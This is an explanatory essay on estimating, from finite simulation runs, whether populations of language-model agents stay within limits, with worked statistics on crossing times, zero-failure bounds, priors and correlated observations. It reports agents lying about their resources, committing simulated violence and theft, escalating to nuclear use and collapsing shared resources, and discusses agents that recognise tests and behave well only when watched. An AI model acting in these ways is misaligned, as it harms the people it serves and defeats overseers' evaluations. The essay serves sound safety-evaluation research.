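# Inferring long-run boundedness of AI agent populations from finite simulation runs

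## What it means for an agent population to stay bounded

A population of AI agents is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Each agent is usually a language model running in a loop. A program describes the situation to the model, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and then describes the new situation. In a simulated town of ten such agents, much of what each one reads results from the actions of the other nine. Researchers build these simulations to see how a population behaves without human intervention, and they often want to know whether it stays within limits, such as whether the agents use a shared resource without exhausting it, whether conflict between them stays below some level of violence, and whether they keep to the rules in their prompts.

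A population that stays within such a limit is bounded, but the term is hard to apply, mainly because it doesn't specify how long the population must stay there. Simulations cover hours, days or at most weeks. Anyone who wants to deploy a population cares about months or years, and usually has no simulation that long.

### Runs, seeds and horizons

A run is one execution of the whole simulated population from start to stop. The researcher first sets the starting condition, which consists of the agents' initial prompts, roles, memories, resources and opinions. Much of what follows is random, because language models pick their words at random from a range of likely ones and many environments add random events. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so the same seed and starting condition should produce the same run.

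That ideal is hard to reach with language-model agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose agents can read live weather reports, news and the internet. The researcher can switch these feeds off, but while they are on, a random seed can't control what they return. A repeated run then starts from the same condition but should be expected to take a somewhat different course. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found that the numbers varied between runs of the same set-up, but the broad outcome stayed the same. Their published figures come from one representative run of each set-up.

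The horizon is the length of simulated time, or the number of steps, that a run covers. Horizons are short mainly because every step costs money. According to *SocioVerse2* (2026), a run of 15 steps with 19,235 agents takes about 275,000 calls to a language model, even after grouping similar agents. Runs with fewer agents can have longer horizons. The Agentopia project aims to run 100 agents through several simulated years, and *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a cut-down version with five agents. It reports how far the runs got and why they stopped, but does not treat five agents as a representative population.

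If the agents know how many rounds a run will last, that number is part of the starting condition. Agents who share a fishery and know which round is the last have no reason to leave any fish in the water at the end. A 12-round run therefore can't be treated as the first 12 rounds of a 120-round run.

### A resource, an escalation and a misconduct limit

The fishery comes from GovSim, a test in which agents harvest from a common pool that regrows between rounds. A full pool grows back completely if the agents take half of it, but it is gone for good if they take nearly everything in one round. Half the pool per round is therefore a natural resource limit. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim for 120 rounds, ten times the default, with agents that followed a reasoning scheme the team had designed. In the fishery, the agents kept the pool at capacity until the end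 game. In two harder versions, half the runs had ended by round 12 for a pasture and by round 28 for a polluted river.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 crisis games. Each action has a number on an escalation ladder, though the models see only verbal descriptions. Tactical nuclear use starts at 450, threats of strategic strikes at 850, and full strategic nuclear war is 1,000. Whether Claude's play counts as bounded depends on the chosen limit, since Claude crossed 450 in 86% of its games but never crossed 1,000.

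Akkil and colleagues measured misconduct by counting the punches, thefts and acts of arson that agents committed over 15 days in five worlds of ten agents each. The worlds had the same rules and starting conditions and differed only in their underlying models. The count stayed at zero in the world of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, but rose almost in a straight line to the last day in the Gemini 3 Flash world.

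These counts also show that whether a population looks bounded depends on what is measured. A running total can only go up, so a population that offends at any steady rate, however low, will eventually exceed any limit on the total. A limit on misconduct makes more sense as a limit on offences per day, or as zero offences. The measure can also be too narrow. The Claude agents that committed no crimes told more verified lies than any other population. In these 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none, while the ledger showed that it had some. In the GPT-5-mini world, the crime count stayed near zero, but all ten agents died within the 15 days. Dead agents can't offend, so a low count should be reported along with how long the agents survived.

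In Payne's games, the number of crossings also depends on whether a researcher measures the models' choices or what happened in the game. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but both times it had chosen a lower action (950 in one game, 725 in the other) before a built-in accident rule pushed the action to the top of the ladder. A researcher would therefore record two crossings of 1,000 by GPT-5.2 when measuring what happened, but none when measuring its choices.

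### The first crossing time and four claims about it

Write X(t) for the measured quantity at step t, and L for the limit. The first crossing time τ is the first step at which the quantity reaches the limit:

τ = min { t : X(t) ≥ L }, with τ = ∞ if X(t) stays below L for ever.

Reaching the limit counts as crossing it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) likewise tracks the first moment at which the delay in a wireless network reaches a critical threshold. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2's actions on turns 17, 18 and 19 were 175, 80 and 1,000, so with L = 1,000, τ is 19. If the game had stopped after turn 18, the record would have ended at 80, far below the limit and down from 175 the turn before.

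Calling a population bounded can mean any of four things. Let T be the simulation's horizon, H a longer horizon, and δ an acceptably small probability.

- No crossing in this run: τ > T in the run at hand.
- Bounded up to the simulated horizon: P(τ ≤ T) ≤ δ.
- Bounded up to a longer horizon: P(τ ≤ H) ≤ δ, with H > T.
- Long-run bounded: P(τ = ∞) ≥ 1 − δ. In the strictest version δ is zero and no run ever crosses.

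"No crossing in this run" describes what has already happened, and anyone can check it in the log. The other claims are about the system that produced the log, and they get stronger down the list, since a population that never crosses also does not cross before H. A claim can be much stronger than the one before it. If Yuan and colleagues had stopped the polluted-river game at the default 12 rounds, they would have missed every collapse between rounds 13 and 28.

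Two other statements sound like boundedness but are much weaker. "The quantity always returns below the limit" allows any number of crossings, provided each one ends. That may be good enough for a queue of unanswered requests, but not for a nuclear exchange. "Violations are rare on average" caps the share of time spent over the limit, but still permits an occasional disaster. In the GovSim collapses, for example, the agents took almost exactly the sustainable half in ordinary rounds, then divided up the whole pool in a single round. Yuan and colleagues conclude that being right on average is not enough when the resource cannot recover.

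### Why one crossing can refute what no record can prove

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes safety properties of computer programs from liveness properties, and the distinction applies directly to agent populations. A safety property holds if some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point, and later steps cannot undo it. "The quantity never reaches L" is a safety property, and a log that ends at step τ is enough to refute it. A liveness property holds if some good thing eventually happens, and no partial execution can rule that out. "The quantity always returns below L" is a liveness property, because however long the quantity has been over the limit, it may fall back below L on the next step. A finite log also cannot refute a claim about a long-run average, because the first million steps have no effect on an average over infinitely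 many.

A finite log can refute the claim that the delay always returns below the threshold if the claim includes a deadline. For example, "it always returns within 100 steps" is false once the delay has stayed above the threshold for more than 100 steps. López uses this kind of deadline, counting a failure only when the delay stays above the threshold throughout a fixed grace period.

A single crossing refutes only the strictest version of the long-run claim, the one with δ = 0. If the claim is that at least 99% of runs never cross, then even when it is true, a set of twenty runs would include at least one crossing up to 18% of the time. One crossing is therefore evidence against this weaker claim but does not refute it.

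No set of clean finite runs can prove that a population stays bounded. If the runs have length T, a population that behaves identically up to step T and crosses at step T + 1 would have produced exactly the same logs. The same problem arises in ordinary systems. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) work with Markov chains, systems in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. They note that watching runs from outside, with no knowledge of the inner workings, is enough to check a claim with a fixed horizon but not one without a horizon. In their example, a run enters a pair of states and moves back and forth between them. There may be an exit that the run has not yet taken, with a probability so low that nobody would expect to see it. If the exit exists, the run will eventually take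 it with certainty, and the probability of ending up in the state of interest is 1 instead of 0.5.

Daca and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then seeing both states about 500 times without an exit gives 99% confidence that there is none (0.99 to the power 500 is about 0.007). This method seems hard to apply to language-model agents. A model assigns tiny probabilities to many possible next words, so any valid lower bound would also be tiny. And agents with growing memories, like those in Emergence World, hardly ever return to exactly the same state, let alone 500 times.

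### A backlog that always empties and still passes every limit

A small example shows how the claims differ. A team of agents works through a queue of tasks. At each step the backlog goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6, except that a downward step from 0 leaves it at 0. The backlog starts empty, and the limit is 20.

This backlog always returns to 0. While it is above 0 it shrinks by 0.2 per step on average, so from a height of k it takes 5k steps on average to empty. (A drift condition is a general rule of this kind, from the average change in one step to the long run.)

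It also passes every limit eventually. Twenty upward steps in a row will take it to 20 or higher from any height, and the probability of that is 0.4 to the power 20, about 1 in 91 million. Every new block of twenty steps has the same chance, whatever came before, so the probability that such a run never happens is zero. The same argument works for a limit of 200 or 2,000.

How long does it take? Let m(k) be the mean number of steps the backlog needs to get from k to k + 1 for the first time. From 0 it only has to wait for an upward step, so m(0) = 1/0.4 = 2.5. From any higher k, one step passes, and with probability 0.6 the backlog has dropped to k − 1 and must first climb back to k before it can try again:

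m(k) = 1 + 0.6 × [m(k − 1) + m(k)], which rearranges to m(k) = 2.5 + 1.5 × m(k − 1).

The first values are 2.5, 6.25 and 11.875, and the general formula is m(k) = 7.5 × 1.5^k − 5. Adding these up from k = 0 to k = L − 1 gives the mean time to reach L from 0:

E[τ] = 15 × (1.5^L − 1) − 5L.

For L = 20, this is 49,764 steps, and the final move from 19 to 20 accounts for a third of them. The average is 800 steps for a limit of 10 and about 2.9 million for a limit of 30. At *SocioVerse2*'s rate of calls per step, simulating 50,000 steps would take more than 900 million calls.

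Suppose a researcher can run each simulation for only 1,000 steps. An excursion begins each time the backlog leaves 0, and the chance that it reaches 20 before returning to 0 is 0.5/(1.5^20 − 1), about 1 in 6,650. An excursion lasts 5 steps on average, and the average wait before the next is 2.5 steps, so a run contains about 133 excursions. The chance that the backlog reaches 20 during a run is then about 133/6,650, or 2%. (The true figure is nearer 1.9% because the backlog starts at 0 and needs time to climb.) The probability that twenty independent runs all stay below 20 is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. In a typical run that does so, the backlog peaks at around 11, well below 20.

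| Statement about the backlog, with limit 20 | What is true |
|---|---|
| No crossing in one run of 1,000 steps | Holds in about 98% of runs |
| Bounded up to 1,000 steps | Chance of crossing about 2% |
| Bounded up to 10,000 steps | Chance of crossing about 18% |
| Bounded up to 100,000 steps | Chance of crossing about 87% |
| Never crosses | Probability 0 |
| Always returns to 0 | Probability 1 |
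| Rarely over the limit on average | At 20 or above in about 3 steps out of 10,000 |

A long stretch without a crossing also barely changes how much longer the backlog should take to cross. *Relaxation times are stationary hitting times of large sets* (2023) restates Aldous and Brown's inequality for reversible Markov chains, such as the backlog, whose long-run behaviour looks the same played forwards or backwards. The inequality compares the mean wait for a crossing from an ordinary moment in the chain's long-run behaviour with the mean wait after a very long stretch without a crossing. The two differ by at most the relaxation time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the chain. For the backlog, the relaxation time is about 50 steps and the mean wait is about 50,000. After 10,000 steps without a crossing, the expected wait is still about 50,000 more steps, so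 the hazard rate, the chance of crossing at the next step given no crossing so far, is nearly constant.

Real agent populations can change more abruptly than the backlog, which moves one unit at a time, so an observer sees it pass 15 before it reaches 20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues, who used language models as national leaders and saw some escalations that were sudden and hard to predict. In GovSim, the harvest went from half the pool to nearly all of it from one round to the next.

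## What a set of runs without failures shows

A run fails if the population crosses its limit before the horizon, and is clean otherwise. Clean runs make a high chance of crossing implausible, but no number of them can prove that the population will never cross. A short calculation shows how high the chance could still plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.5, ten clean runs in a row would turn up about once in a thousand attempts, so seeing them is good evidence against p = 0.5. The usual convention rejects every p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper bound:

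p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. With fewer runs, the exact formula is better.

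| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 3 | 63% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For the task backlog with a limit of 20, the true chance of crossing in a 1,000-step run is about 2%. Twenty clean runs would give an upper bound of 14%, which is valid but seven times the true chance. Lowering the bound to 2% takes 149 clean runs in a row, which a backlog with a true chance of 2% produces only 5% of the time. A researcher can therefore usually show only a bound well above the true chance. Someone who plans 300 runs to show a bound of 1% has a 90% chance of a clean record only if the true chance of crossing is about 1 in 2,850 or lower.

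Tests of agents often involve far fewer runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 224 runs in which a single agent, based on the model Opus 4.6, did office tasks such as closing a support case or correcting the price in a contract. The agent did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. It did no damage on the other tasks, but each was run only 8 or 16 times. For a task with no damage in eight runs, the upper limit on the damage rate is 37% (by a slightly stricter, two-sided version of the formula), which is higher than the 33% limit for the task with damage in five runs. If a task had a damage rate of 16%, the same as the rate observed on that task, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing no damage in eight runs.

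### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that if many researchers apply the formula to their own sets of independent runs, at least 95% of them will get a bound at or above the true p. It is not the probability that a particular population is safe, or even that its p is below 14%. Either probability also depends on how plausible each value of p was before the runs.

The bound is also a poor estimate of p. A population with 300 clean runs has a bound of 1% and one with 10 clean runs has a bound of 26%, but the difference comes entirely from the number of runs. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe how Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's cautious upper bound as the test's false-positive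 rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the paper's own, lower estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

### Comparing two failure rates

The likelihood ratio measures how much a record without failures should shift belief between two possible failure rates. It is the probability of the record under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates it for 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. The probability of no failures in 520 trials is 0.594 at a failure rate of 0.001 and 0.771 at a rate of 0.0005, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 44%.

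Each run without a failure is weaker evidence for a lower failure rate when failures are already rare. Suppose one possible failure rate is twice another. Reducing the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of ten takes 458 runs without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur allows that where failures would be common, a clean record is surprising and can count for more than one observed failure. The table converts Kaur's figures for 520 trials into likelihood ratios and adds a row for 0.2%. Ratios below 1 favour the lower rate, and those above 1 favour the higher.

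| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a crossing rate of about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], where r is the lower rate divided by the higher. When the lower rate is half the higher, this is 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 trials. The clean record is the stronger evidence above that rate and the weaker evidence below it.

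At the top of the table, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. If the true rate were 1%, for example, 520 trials should include about five failures. Kaur notes that a single failure favors the lower rate above twice the crossing rate. With 520 trials, a clean record therefore outweighs a failure that counts in the other direction only between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For 20 runs, the range is about 3.5% to 7%. A single reproducible failure also establishes that the system can fail in that way, which no clean record can settle.

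Besides adding runs, a researcher can get more evidence by using a test that better distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones. Kaur considers a test that an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Passing it once cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if the unsafe system failed on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. For a population of agents sharing a fishery, a sudden drop in the fish stock might serve as such a test. The test would be nearly useless if careful populations also failed it most of the time. To find the 90% figure, the researcher also has to run the test on a population known to be unsafe.

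### Adding a prior belief

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over p before any runs, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next run is clean after n clean runs as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty clean runs this is 21/22, leaving a 4.5% chance that the next run fails. There is also a 95% probability that p is below 13%. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound but does not justify a probability statement about p. The chance that another twenty runs will all be clean is only 21/41, or 51%.

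Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same for software that runs continuously with a constant failure rate. After a period of any length without failures, an observer with no prior knowledge should assign a 50% chance to another period of the same length without failures.

Treating all values of p as equally likely is rarely realistic, since it assigns a 50% probability to failure rates above 50%. Other priors give very different answers. Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. With a prior based on that rate, the same data give a limit of 0.11%, about sixteen times lower.

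When the target is demanding, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their solutions, the observer gave the program a 46% chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate the testing time for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

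Few people can honestly state a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs. It then computes the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives as examples 80% confidence that a robot cannot fail catastrophically in a certain state, and 90% confidence that the chance of such a failure is below 0.001.

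Apply the second belief to a population, and suppose the question is whether p is at most 1%. The worst prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly 0.001 and the other 10% just above 1%. After n clean runs, confidence that p is at most 1% is then at least

0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n).

Twenty runs without failures raise confidence in long-run boundedness from 90% to 91.5%, and 300 raise it to 99.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the general theorem.

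The belief that failure is impossible has a much larger effect. With 80% confidence that p is exactly zero, and nothing assumed about the other 20%, twenty clean runs reduce the worst-case chance of failure in the next run to 0.4%, compared with 4.5% under Laplace's rule. Only this kind of belief can support a claim that no future run will ever fail. If p is above zero, however small, a run will eventually fail, so the probability that no run ever fails cannot exceed the probability that p is zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reaches the same limit for software and shows that it falls to zero after a single failure.

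### Whether good design can rule failure out

A developer might say that a population is so well designed that it cannot fail, and offer this as the prior. Littlewood and Strigini's *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) partly supports the argument. Good development practice aims to avoid and remove faults, so it is evidence that a program has none, but it is not direct evidence for a particular failure rate, such as less than one failure in a billion hours. So good design, if it supports any belief, supports the belief in perfection that a long-run claim needs.

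In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini estimated how strong that belief can be by applying Laplace's rule to the development method itself. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, the chance that it succeeds in the eleventh is 11/12, so the chance that it fails is about 8%. They think even this is optimistic, because the new product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters. A claim of perfection is harder still to support, because the ten earlier products may have had faults that hadn't shown up yet. In 2011 they were still complaining that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini starts from the observation that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

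Redundancy is a common reason for confidence in a design. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a joint failure should occur less than once in a billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure, and the designers would take this as confirmation that the failures are independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. Three monitoring agents that run on the same language model seem likely to share even more blind spots.

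How confidently we can rule out a failure in an agent population depends on what prevents it. If the simulated town's program has no action for arson, anyone who checks the program can justifiably believe that no agent will commit arson. If the action exists and only the model's training or prompt discourages it, a probability of exactly zero is very hard to defend because the model samples its words randomly, though it may still be reasonable to believe that p is below 0.001. Crime counts in Emergence World differed greatly between models, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about another.

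### Three premises of every bound

The calculations so far, Bayesian ones included, rest on three premises:

- The runs are independent.
- The process in the test is the same as the process in use.
- The detector registers every failure.

Runs that share a model and a prompt may not be independent. If so, a record without failures is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. Some conservative Bayesian methods let the assessor include doubt about independence in the analysis. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), for example, takes as inputs the assessor's confidence that tests are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent.

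Breaking the second can make the record worthless. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a system is harmful only in situations that almost never occur in the test but make up nearly all of its use. The test finds no harm, but the system does harm in almost every use. Real tests and real use can differ considerably. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from ordinary chatbot users and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what attackers write. Running more of the same tests doesn't help. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI models, notes that a larger sample reduces uncertainty only about the situations the audit generates, and that a type of situation it never generates cannot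 affect the measured rate.

The third premise is easier to quantify. If the detector catches a share s of failures, each run shows one with probability s × p, so the upper bound on p is the usual bound divided by s. If the detector catches half of all failures, the upper bound after twenty clean runs is 28% instead of 14%. If it catches a tenth, the bound is still 10% after 300 clean runs. A low share is plausible for hidden misconduct such as lying. Emergence World counted lying as verified only where records contradicted what an agent said. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the judgement of what counts as a failure more important.

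### Agents that recognise a test

If agents behave differently when they infer that they are in a test, the second premise fails, and better sampling may not fix the problem. Suppose the agents recognise the test in a share w of runs and never fail in those runs. A test run then fails with probability (1 − w)p, so the usual bound has to be divided by 1 − w. If the agents recognise the test in 90% of runs, 300 runs without failures give an upper bound of 10% on p, and 20 such runs give a bound above 100%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

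Even this assumes that recognition happens independently in each run. It more likely comes from something all the runs share, such as an implausible town or a prompt that reads like an exam question. In that case the agents recognise either every test or none, and a thousand clean runs can't show which. Kaur makes the similar point that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers a test, that strategy limits the total information the trials can carry, however many there are. The problem may be worse in a population, because an agent that recognises the test can tell the others.

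A known unsafe reference model helps only if it responds to the test as the model under examination does. If the reference model fails openly while the other hides its behaviour, Kaur's calculation overstates how much evidence a clean result provides. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finite test cannot rule out an attacker who waits until a system is approved before changing its behaviour.

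### Zeros in laboratory reports

To use any of these formulas, a reader needs to know how many trials lie behind a zero. Singh looked for one safety claim from each of eight AI developers, in documents published between January 2025 and August 2026, and found seven. Three of the claims came with counts:

- OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 attempts by o3-mini at one task.
- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts at each.
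- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each.

In these tests, a success by the model is the worrying outcome. The claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Of these, only Microsoft's stated a zero, a 0% rate of defects related to self-harm for its model Phi-4-Mini. Without a denominator or a rounding rule, that figure might mean no defects in 50 trials or four in 1,000. Singh found no suitable document for Mistral. The audit is not an estimate of how often developers leave out denominators, because Singh's selection rule favoured zeros and near-zeros with counts, and a developer may give full figures elsewhere.

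Even when the number of trials is given, the bound depends on what counts as one trial. OpenAI's ten attempts fit the formula fairly well and leave an upper bound of 26% per attempt on that task. Anthropic's four challenges would leave a bound of 53% if they were a random sample of all such challenges, but they are not. For any one of those challenges, 30 failed attempts leave a bound of about 10% per attempt, provided the attempts are independent. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

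The natural unit for a population of agents is the whole run, however many agents and steps it contains. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in Emergence World committed no crimes in a single published run of 15 days. Based on that run alone, the upper bound on the chance of at least one crime in 15 days is 95%. If two of the team's repeat runs also had no crimes, the bound would fall to 63%.

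## How many independent observations a simulation contains

Agents or actions in the same simulation run count as separate trials only if they are independent. Suppose a ten-agent town runs for 15 days and none of its thousands of actions is a crime. If the whole run counts as one trial, the upper bound on the chance of a crime during a run is 95%, at 95% confidence. Treating each agent as a trial gives a bound of 26% on the chance that an agent commits a crime during a run, and treating each of 10,000 actions as a trial gives a bound of 0.03% per action.

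All three figures give the same bound for the population as a whole. If the agents are independent and each has up to a 26% chance of committing a crime, the chance that none of the ten commits one in another run could be as low as 0.74 to the power 10, or about 5%. The bound on the chance of a crime somewhere in the town is therefore 95% again, and the 10,000 actions give 95% in the same way. Splitting a run into smaller units does not strengthen a claim about the whole population over the same horizon. It can strengthen a claim about something smaller, such as the average agent, but only to the extent that the units are independent.

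### Agents, messages and steps depend on one another

Agents in a simulation react to each other, so their actions are not independent observations. In Emergence World's Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor on the first day, and Anchor punched back within the minute. Just over an hour later a third agent stole from Anchor, and by the end of the day five of the ten agents had committed violations. Some of the five may have offended only because another agent had attacked them. Akkil and colleagues describe chains of retaliation that continued for the whole run.

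Messages have the same problem. In the Claude town, the team's language model classifier flagged 29 deceptive actions, but these came from only about six episodes, since an agent that sends one false claim to five others produces five flags.

Successive steps also repeat much of the same information. If the task backlog is 8 at one step, it can only be 7 or 9 at the next. For estimating the average backlog, about 49 consecutive steps provide as much information as one independent reading, so a run of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 20. Even this estimate assumes that the backlog's next length depends only on its current length. If agents keep diaries and long-term memories, events on the first day may still affect the backlog on the last.

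*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, defines pseudoreplication as the mistake of counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Researchers can avoid it by finding the level at which the experiment draws new conditions and counting only units at that level. In a simulation, that level is usually the seed, so each run counts as one observation. The guide recommends at least 10 seeds, preferably 30, and substantially more for questions about rare extremes.

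### The effective sample size

Some questions are about individual agents, such as how often an average agent lies. For these questions, ten agents in one run usually provide more information than one agent but less than ten independent agents. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would provide as much information as those ten agents.

Let n be the total number of agents over all runs and m the number in each run. The within-run correlation ρ is the share of the total variation between agents that comes from differences between runs. It is 1 if all agents in a run behave alike and only the runs differ, and 0 if knowing the run tells us nothing about an agent. Then:

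effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's measurement has variance σ², the average over m independent agents has variance σ²/m. If the agents are correlated, each one has covariance ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others, which raises the variance of the average to σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. The bracketed factor is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

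Medical researchers use the same correction when they assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, as *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* explains. Most correlations in such grouped studies lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Bara (2026) shows in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that the formula is exact for normally distributed observations with equal variances and equal pairwise correlations.

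With ten agents per run and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The ten agents then provide as much information as 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent agents. The table gives other cases.

| Within-run correlation | 1 run of 10 agents | 20 runs of 10 agents | 20 runs of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 105 | 183 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 54 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36 | 40 |
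| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Adding agents to a run soon stops increasing the effective sample size by much, because one run is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent agents, where ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten. Doubling the number of runs always doubles the effective sample size.

A researcher needs several runs to estimate ρ, because a single run contains no information about how runs differ. The runs must also include some failures, since a record without any has no variation to divide between runs and agents. Without both, the safe choice is to set ρ to 1 and count runs. The resulting bound also holds for agents, whatever the true correlation, because the chance that a particular agent fails cannot exceed the chance that at least one agent in its run does.

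### What happened when eight copies of a model talked

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of a model remain comparable after they interact. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B, which differed only in a private brief about how to divide a budget. In one set of runs, the copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds within two separate groups of four. In another, they had the same briefs but never talked. Every copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after.

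The copies that talked changed their answers more than those that did not. For each of two budget topics, their total change across the questionnaire's five traits was about 0.9 points larger. This is a small difference of about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether each copy or each run counts as an observation. For the first topic, treating every copy as an observation gives a p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance alone) below one in ten million. Treating each run as an observation gives 0.0008, the smallest p-value possible when comparing eight runs with five. With three runs on each side, the p-value could never fall below 0.10, however many agents each run contained.

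Conversation may not be the main cause. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of calls as the copies that talked showed about three quarters of the extra change, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated the within-run correlation of the changes, which ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, 40 agents provide only as much information as 21 independent ones. But that value came from runs in which the copies never talked, and the estimates for runs with conversation were −0.08 and 0.03. Each estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five to eight runs, and there is no sign that talking made copies in the same run more alike on this measure. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate. Their correlations don't establish this, but it is still the right rule, because the copies influenced one another and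 counting runs is safe at any correlation. Misconduct may also be far more correlated than questionnaire answers, especially if agents retaliate.

### Copies of one model share its errors

Agents that run on the same model can fail together even if they never communicate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the formula, 30 such answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, so answers from even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent answers.

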